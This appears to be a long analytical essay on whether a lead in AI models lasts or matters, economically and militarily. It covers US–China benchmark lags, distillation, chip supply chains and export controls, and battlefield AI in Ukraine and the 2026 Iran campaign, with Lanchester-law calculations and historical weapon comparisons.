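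Agents could make it harder for customers to switch developers. A company that builds agents on one developer's platform has to connect them to its databases, decide what they may do and test them, and it may have to redo much of this work to switch platforms. In the bottom row of the table, OpenAI leads and Anthropic is far behind (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Companies can spend more on one developer's models while building their agents on another's platform. If the platforms become hard to leave, API spending in 2026 may be a poor guide to who wins.

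Prices suggest strong competition. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token (a word or part of a word) on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent from early January to late November 2026. Part of the fall reflects a change in what people buy. Agents reread the same text many times, and sellers charge only about an eighth as much for text they have already stored. Customers also moved to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models' share of tokens rose from 31 to 78 percent in a year. But closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, so many customers will pay much more for a better model when the work is important enough.

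OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they wanted an easy way to switch between models. By Menlo Ventures' figures, open-weight models account for 19 percent of large companies' usage and 4 percent of their spending.

### Chips and cloud computing

The suppliers behind AI models are more concentrated than the sellers of models. In late 2025, Amazon had a little under 30 percent of the world cloud computing market, Microsoft about 20 percent and Google about 13 percent. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips that AI companies buy. Programmers have written software for Nvidia's chips since 2007, so a competitor has to match the chips and also persuade people to rewrite or convert their programs. Google and Amazon design their own chips and are large enough to rewrite or convert the software themselves. Almost all of these companies, including Nvidia, depend on Taiwan's TSMC to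 manufacture their best chips, and TSMC depends on ASML.

The leading companies in this chain are in several countries. The United States has the best AI models, the largest cloud companies and the leading chip designer, but Taiwan has the best chip factories, South Korea makes most of the memory and the Netherlands makes the lithography machines. Leading in AI models didn't give the United States the lead in chipmaking, memory or lithography.

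### From a winning company to a winning country

Competition between companies can be fierce while a country's lead stays secure. If every Anthropic customer moved to OpenAI, the American market share would stay the same. So frequent changes at the top are good evidence against one company dominating AI, but much weaker evidence against American dominance. The rise of open-weight models is more relevant to competition between countries, because many of the best ones are Chinese.

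Borders also limit how much of the world market one company can win. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, where people use models from Chinese developers instead. Even if AI became as concentrated as search, there could easily be one winner in America and another in China.

How much a country gains when one of its companies wins depends partly on how much of the new technology's value the company keeps. If an invention cuts the cost of a product by $10 and the price falls by $9, the producer keeps $1, and that dollar shrinks as competitors copy the invention. In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits across American business from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of new technology, while nearly all the rest went to consumers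 through lower prices.

Suppose an American AI company creates $1,000 of value and keeps 2.2 percent, or $22, while users get the rest. If a quarter of the users' benefit goes to Americans, they receive another $244. The United States gains $266 in total, and the rest of the world gains $734. If the company could keep half the value, the American total would rise to $625. The leader's gain therefore depends a great deal on how much competition its companies face. These totals exclude other gains to the leader, such as high wages for local engineers and the tax they pay.

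Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average for a whole economy in which rivals could usually copy new ideas. It can't show that AI companies will keep as small a share, because people who expect one company to dominate AI also expect that rivals won't be able to copy it. The falling prices of 2026 are more direct evidence, and so far they suggest users are getting much of the benefit.

The best reply to Nordhaus is that profit is a poor measure of what a country gains from controlling something others can't replace. ASML's sales in 2024 were about €28 billion, roughly a twentieth of what the world spent on chips. Yet no company can make the most advanced chips in large numbers without its machines. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and it could have blocked those sales even if the Netherlands had earned nothing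 from the company.

A lead in AI models would work the same way only if foreign customers had no good alternative and needed years to find or build one. Customers who lost access to the best American model today could switch to an open-weight model within days and would be a few months behind. Losing access to the best chips would hurt them more. American officials can restrict sales of chips that Nvidia designs, but they need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands to control how those chips are made.

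## How long does a lead in AI last?

American companies have had better AI models than Chinese ones for most of the time since 2023. At the end of 2026, they are between three and ten months ahead. Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up to the level of earlier American models, but by the time they do, American companies usually have better ones.

### The gap in late 2026

Most researchers measure the gap by taking a model's test score and finding the date a rival's model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

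A lag like this grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the model didn't get any worse over the next month.

Others have used the same method on different abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), each give an estimate for hacking. The last row of the table is Dan Wang's estimate for American and Chinese laboratories in general.

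| What the estimate covers | Date (2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | December | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October | 6–7 months |
| Laboratories in general (Freedom Frequency) | November | 6–9 months |

Every row but the last compares open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is a fair guide to the gap between China and the US, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the gap could be slightly smaller than these figures indicate.

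### Why the estimates differ

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can practice on public questions, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual problem would notice.

The gap also seems to be wider on long tasks. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on short hacking exercises as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. When NIST, the US government's standards institute, ran the same attack, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

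A single headline score can mislead too. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's best-known index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months the whole time. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

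Months are an awkward unit for measuring a lead, because models improve faster in some months than in others. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's index and was 177 days behind the frontier. Kimi scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The 84 days between Ergo and Kimi therefore corresponded to 14 points, while the 93 days between Kimi and the frontier corresponded to 31, because Claude Fable 5.2 had just raised the top score to 368.

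By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as models 4.4 months behind them can. If the doubling took only two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

Lower prices help the follower. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A user with a fixed budget can give a cheaper model many more attempts, which makes up for some of the difference in quality.

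### The trend since 2023

Stanford University's yearly AI Index uses Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, to compare American and Chinese models. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 and by 39 points in March 2026. Arena's scores follow a version of Hirshleifer's difference formula, which can convert these leads into expected win rates. Leaving ties aside, people would have preferred the American model about 85 percent of the time in 2023 and about 56 percent in 2026.

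Nearly all of that narrowing happened before the spring of 2025. The American lead on Arena fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, but was 2.7 percent in March 2026. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index also grew, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In hacking, the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, then fell to four to seven. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

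Two analyses seem to disagree about the earlier trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, with DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The analyses used different tests, but the models also differed. V3 mostly answered straight away, while R1 first worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 models had begun to do only four months earlier. A single release can therefore reduce a follower's lag from nearly ten months to four.

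Between 2024 and 2025, the ratio of American to Chinese private investment in AI nearly doubled, but the gap between the two countries' models barely moved. Private investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of about 12 to 1. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, or 23 to 1. These figures leave out Chinese government money, and much of the American investment went into data centers and companies that may take years to show results.

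### How followers catch up

Followers learn a lot from **published research**, and sometimes just from knowing that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek matched the first version in 130 days and then published its own method. Published research also helps the leader, because American companies can learn from Chinese work. According to the Stanford report, Chinese work received 20.6 percent of AI citations in 2024 and American work received 12.6 percent.

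**Staff** take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them work in the United States, where pay is higher and researchers have more compute. But the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, although more still arrive than leave. About a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had studied at American institutions, and most of those went back to China. Nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers had studied or trained in China, so it would probably have had a strong team without the ones who had studied in America.

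**Open weights** let a follower start from a finished model. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, developers around the world soon built new models on it. American open weights now do little to help China catch up, because China's own open-weight models are better, and American firms have begun to build on them.

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could close the gap overnight. The known cases are less serious. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

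The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability may matter most to how long a lead lasts. Abiri reports that the price of using a model of fixed quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer match the frontier within a year.

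A rough calculation shows how falling costs can turn a very large lead in compute into a short lead in models. Suppose that:

- the United States has seven times China's compute;
- compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both countries;
- training a model of a given quality gets 70 percent cheaper each year, so the same compute goes 3.3 times as far.

The amount of training a Chinese company can pay for then grows about eightfold a year (2.5 × 3.3), so America's sevenfold lead in compute delays it by about 11 months. If that lead tripled, to 21 times, the delay would be only about 17 months. Real delays are mostly shorter than 11 months, partly because Chinese companies also copy. However, the 70 percent figure for the fall in costs is old, and a slower fall would make the delay longer.

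### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using another OpenAI model to translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports this example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

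Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

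A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one gives Chinese engineers more credit.

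Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder pointed out that this would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking, because Moonshot may have collected mostly answers about other subjects. But the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched an American model from June in AISI's newer hacking tests. Moonshot must have fixed the weakness within a few months, though nobody outside the company can say whether it did so through more distillation or its own research.

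Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 within 64 days, which suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain how Moonshot caught up. That is enough time to collect answers and retrain an existing model, but probably not enough to build a large model from scratch, so Moonshot must already have had a good one. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months.

It is much less useful for getting ahead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It also stops working if the leader doesn't let outsiders use its best model.

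### Why the lead could last or grow

Compute is the best reason to expect the lead to last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which fits Wang's estimate of a sevenfold lead. In the calculation above, China stays 11 months behind the United States for as long as that ratio holds.

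The United States protects this lead with export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it announced further restrictions on November 16, 2026. Chinese companies respond by renting chips abroad, smuggling them or buying Chinese ones. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Beijing causes part of the shortage itself by limiting purchases from Nvidia to create customers for Chinese chipmakers.

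Abiri doubts that the controls work, and cites DeepSeek, which trained a model comparable to o1 on Nvidia's H800 chips for a reported $6 million. The full cost of developing it was probably much higher. Nvidia had also designed the H800 for China to satisfy the first version of the rules, so DeepSeek's success may only show that those rules were too loose. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents measure effort, and Chinese AI companies lack large numbers of good chips. Kratsios's other accusation against Moonshot, that it had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, is a more direct reason to think that the controls leak.

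Revenue may help the leader as well. Customers pay more for the best model, and that money pays for the chips and researchers needed to build the next one. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task drops steeply, so the leader has to keep finding new tasks to earn high prices.

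Public comparisons may also miss part of the lead, because companies have models that they haven't released. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. A comparison of only the models on general sale that month would have understated the American lead in hacking. But Chinese companies also finish models before they publish them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but held back the weights until November, so Raschka's figure of 64 days slightly overstates how long Moonshot took to catch up. How much of the lead public comparisons miss depends on how much longer American companies wait than Chinese ones, which outsiders don't know.

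### The same country but a different company

The United States has held its lead in AI much longer than any one American company has. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, up from 157 for the Google model released in early September. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and took the lead alone with 174.

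First place among Chinese open-weight models changes just as often. In hacking, it went from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June to Moonshot's Kimi K3, then back to Z.ai with GLM-5.3, all before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

A company in either country could end this turnover if its best model sped up work on its next one so much that rivals at home and abroad fell behind.

### The durable lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against the idea that countries should drop safety rules to win in AI. That idea rests partly on what Abiri calls the "durable lead assumption", that a country can turn a temporary burst of speed into a technological gap that rivals can't quickly close. Abiri finds this assumption in a 2025 executive order that promises to sustain American dominance and in Google's advice to the White House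 on how to make America's lead last.

Abiri's main evidence is how fast America's lead shrank. On Arena, it fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent in the thirteen months to February 2025. During 2024, it also fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

The Arena lead grew from 1.7 to 2.7 percent in the thirteen months after February 2025, rather than continuing to shrink. The exam results were always weaker evidence, because the best models from both countries had begun to answer most of the questions correctly, so the exams were too easy to show which were better. Abiri is still right that the lead is a matter of months, since no measure from late 2026 shows China as much as a year behind.

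But a lead of a few months can last for years if the leader keeps advancing. Suppose American companies skipped some safety tests and released every model two months sooner. They would be two months further ahead for as long as they skipped the tests, and would lose that gain soon after they resumed them. They might not even gain the full two months, because Chinese companies could start distilling each model two months sooner as well. Since a temporary burst of speed would bring only a temporary gain, the evidence still counts against the assumption as Abiri defines it.

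The lag of a few months measures how long a follower takes to reach a level that someone else has already reached. It does not show how soon China would overtake the United States if American companies stopped work. Abiri quotes two philosophers, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it. Without new American models to learn from, Chinese companies would probably slow down.

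Abiri accepts that even a short lead might be worth having if it brought decisive benefits in that time, such as securing critical infrastructure. Mythos Preview is a partial test of this. While only selected defenders could use it, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks by itself. Epoch AI's researchers then used GLM-5.3 in a controlled test to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The lead had given defenders about five months to find flaws, but they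 still needed time to get the fixes onto people's computers.

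## Would the side with the second-best AI lose a war?

Military officers have a better reason than economists to treat second place as last place. A company with the second-best product can usually still sell it, but a country whose army is almost as good as its enemy's may lose the war, and can then lose its territory, government or independence. It also can't rent its enemy's AI while the fighting goes on.

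### The argument from decision speed

Officers usually add an argument about speed from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. He described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. One of his examples was the Korean War, in which American F-86 jets beat Soviet-built MiG-15s that could climb faster and fly higher. The F-86 pilot had a clearer view and lighter controls, so he could notice changes and switch maneuvers sooner. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was responding to maneuvers the F-86 pilot had already stopped making.

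AI could give a whole army the same advantage. Suppose a gun crew needs 10 minutes after firing to pack up and leave. An enemy that takes 15 minutes to find the gun, choose a weapon and hit the spot will hit an empty field. If AI cuts that time to 8 minutes, the enemy will hit the gun. The surviving crews then have to hide more and fire less, which makes the enemy's next attack easier. A small lead in speed can therefore decide the fight, as in a contest with a very high m.

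In an interview carried by Fox News, General Murray ranked the ability to "see, understand, decide and act faster than an adversary" first among the uses of fast AI. John Brennan and Adarsh Kulkarni work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, they suggested that wars that once took years may take months or weeks, and that commanders will have only seconds to make some decisions. If they are right, the slower side would have no time to copy the enemy's AI or build more weapons.

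The faster side gains little if the slower side is also fast enough. In the gun example, if one side needs eight minutes and the other five, both hit a gun that takes ten minutes to leave. AI also shortens only some of the steps. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 550 miles an hour, so a target 550 miles away has about an hour to move, however quickly a commander decides to fire.

Speed doesn't help if the information is wrong, because a fast army then makes its mistakes faster too. Boyd himself thought orientation was the most important step. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that an enemy could corrupt the data and models that commanders rely on.

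### What a small edge is worth in battle

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat, which is useful for estimating how much better weapons are worth. It assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing and how effective they are:

B's losses per minute = a × (number of A's units)

A's losses per minute = b × (number of B's units)

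Here a and b are the effectiveness of each side's units. It follows that a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the battle, where A and B are the numbers of units left. This is Lanchester's square law. The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and loses a smaller share of its strength.

Suppose each side starts with 1,000 units and AI makes A's units 20 percent more effective than B's, so a is 1.2 and b is 1. The constant is 1.2 million minus 1 million, or 200,000. When B has no units left, 1.2 × A² must equal 200,000, so A still has about 408 units, or two-fifths of its original force.

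But B could have canceled that edge with about 10 percent more units, because 1,095 squared is 1.2 million. The table gives the results for other edges.

| How much better A's units are | A's survivors, from 1,000 a side | Extra units B needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 218 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 408 | 10% |
| 100% | 707 | 41% |
| 300% | 866 | 100% |

In the middle column, even a 5 percent edge brings total victory, which supports the slogan. But the last column gives reason to doubt it, because the country with the second-best AI can make up for a large difference in quality if it has the bigger army or more factories.

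The model leaves out a great deal, including the fact that armies usually retreat long before they lose everything. If B gives up after losing 300 of its 1,000 units, A has lost 242, so a 20 percent edge makes only a modest difference. The square law also doesn't apply when units fire into an area because they can't see their targets, or when they fight one-on-one. Lanchester's linear law covers those cases. Under that law, A would have 167 units left after destroying all of B's, and B would need 20 percent more units to match A.

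The model also leaves out terrain, supplies, reinforcements, morale and luck. It always gives victory to the stronger side, as if m were infinite. It keeps a and b fixed, while real armies copy each other and find countermeasures. Finally, nobody knows how to turn a lead in AI models into a value for a, since an AI model that scores 20 percent higher on a test doesn't make a tank 20 percent more effective.

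### AI in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides some of the best evidence of how AI can improve a weapon. Both armies use huge numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the radio link and make the drone miss. With AI guidance, the drone can fly the last stretch alone after the pilot picks a target.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80. Units can then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, roughly a fivefold gain. If AI made every unit in an army five times as effective, an enemy would need about 2.2 times as many units to match it under the square law. But drones are only one weapon among many, and some of the people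 CSIS interviewed were manufacturers with products to sell.

AI-guided drones were also rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones. But *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small attack drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range ones in 2026. Axe thinks this has largely solved the problem of jamming. The longer-range drones have been attacking Russian supply convoys since the spring.

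According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision. One of them detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in video and takes 2.2 seconds to find each item. These figures don't measure how much of the detected equipment Ukraine then destroys.

Ukraine's recent gains have other causes too. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn attribute 75–85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone to drones, and report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026. They credit Ukraine's gains largely to the scale of its drone operations. Ukraine made about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and is on track for 5 to 6 million in 2026. It also steers some drones through fiber-optic cables, which jamming doesn't affect, and hangs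 nets over roads to catch Russian drones. Horowitz and his co-authors think all this makes Ukraine easier to defend but may not make a settlement more likely.

Little of this depends on frontier models. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips inside a drone. An American language model released six months before its Chinese rival wouldn't help much with that.

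Russia's experience fits the slogan even less well, because Russia is nowhere near second in frontier AI. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia adapts open-weight models from Western and Chinese developers, such as Llama and DeepSeek, instead of trying to compete at the frontier. Yet Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to choose targets and no parts that would let an operator control the drone. American companies made more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems.

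Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a lead for long. Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and Russian developers presented their own, the Tyuvik, three months later, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. They announced mass production in May 2025. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that use autonomous guidance.

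### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American staff chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version for the Middle East drew on 179 sources.
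2. Computer vision marks possible targets in the images, and analysts check the labels.
3. For each target, Maven suggests which aircraft or other weapons could strike it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. An officer orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

A language model, Anthropic's Claude, helped staff query the data in plain English. Before Maven, people moved information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. The marine colonel who first ran the project said analysts had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data.

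The gain in speed seems real. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", which is almost exactly Boyd's argument.

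Most published figures measure activity, such as 13,000 targets in 38 days or a peak of 20 billion tokens a day. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, 2026). At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said he didn't know how often the targeting was wrong. Reports put the error rate of similar Israeli systems in Gaza at about 10 percent. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once directed the Pentagon's AI center, questioned the point of hitting a thousand targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might do more.

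On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence had not updated its maps. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Shanahan agreed, though he said he had few facts. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each target may get more time than that, but the pace leaves less time to check whether a map is current.

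AI was not the main reason for American success in the air. The United States had stealth aircraft, satellites, tankers, thousands of guided weapons and experienced crews, and it had crushed Iraq's army in 1991 without anything like Maven. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* similarly argues that the military could use AI well only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people.

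Iran's response is a bigger problem for the argument from speed. Shanahan said that Iran gave up the conventional fight, which it knew it would lose, and used thousands of cheap drones that, as far as he could tell, had no AI. It attacked oil and gas plants in the Gulf and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It had also prepared for attacks on its leaders. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) describes a "mosaic defense", formalized in 2005, in which local commanders can keep fighting without orders from the top. Boyd's method works best against an enemy with one headquarters to confuse, but Iran had many small ones.

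Shuker and Milburn argue that during the ceasefire Iran negotiated from a stronger position than it had held before the war. That judgment is contested, since Iran had lost most of its conventional forces, but it clearly kept the means to fight. In November, US officials believed it still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, more than half of its prewar stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. It could build about 50 more a month.

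The United States, meanwhile, ran short of weapons. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the campaign had cost $33.4 billion by the end of June, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) cites an estimate that US forces probably used half to two-thirds of their stock of certain missile interceptors. Replacing some of them would take at least five years, far longer than America's lead over China in AI models.

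America's very large AI lead over Iran, much larger than its lead over China, helped to win the air battle but didn't force Iran to give in. Bombing alone has rarely won a war, as Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* notes, and the United States didn't invade. China would fight differently because it has the ships, aircraft and missiles to contest the air and sea around Taiwan. A gain in speed might therefore matter more there than it did against Iran, which refused to fight that way.

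### Why months may matter little to an army

An army fights with the AI it has installed, tested and taught people to use, rather than the best model its country has. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls America's few-month lead in models "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If American forces take five years to put a new model into wide use and Chinese forces take four, Chinese soldiers will have AI that is six months more advanced. If both armies took only 30 days, American soldiers would keep the whole six-month lead. The case for caring about a lead of a few months therefore gets stronger as armies adopt AI faster.

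A directive from early 2026 calls for the Pentagon to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon has been much slower so far. Project Maven began in 2017, and soldiers had used versions of the Maven Smart System for years before the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make it a permanent program with its own place in the budget.

Data is one of the main obstacles. CSET studied two military tasks that AI could speed up: resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning daily air missions, which now takes 72 hours. It found that writing the software would be easier than getting the data, much of which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides or their own spreadsheets. AI on the front line also has to work after an enemy has cut the connection to distant data centers. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, points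 out that a model that excels in a Virginia data center is useless if it can't run on hardware in the field.

Political disputes can also lead a country with the world's best AI models to remove one of them from its military. Claude was the only large language model in Maven when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A senior Pentagon official admitted that switching to other models on classified networks was not easy.

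Hacking is probably the main exception. A cyberattack needs no new aircraft or factories, so a lead of a few months could be useful immediately.

### Four weapons that one side had first

The dreadnought, the tank, the atomic bomb and precision strike are good tests of whether being first with a weapon is decisive, because in each case one country had a clear lead.

The British battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns when most battleships had four, and steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead over its main rival lasted less than three years, and Britain won no war with the ship in that time. *Dreadnought* also made Britain's many older battleships nearly obsolete, which left Germany with a smaller gap to close. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships.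 At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, it had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16. Germany sank more ships than it lost, but its fleet returned to port and the British blockade continued.

Britain was also first with the tank, in September 1916. Germany didn't use one of its own design until March 1918 and built only about 20, so the lead lasted at least 18 months. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 British tanks broke through the German lines, but German counterattacks retook much of the ground within three weeks. Tanks helped win the war in 1918, along with better artillery, the blockade and fresh American troops. In 1940 Britain and France had more tanks than Germany, and many were better armored. But Germany put radios in its tanks, grouped them into divisions and coordinated them with aircraft, and it defeated France in six weeks.

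The atomic bomb is the best case for the slogan that second place is last place. The United States had a monopoly from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that it had copied from an American design with the help of spies. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war also mattered. After that, the United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the Communists won the civil war in China. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

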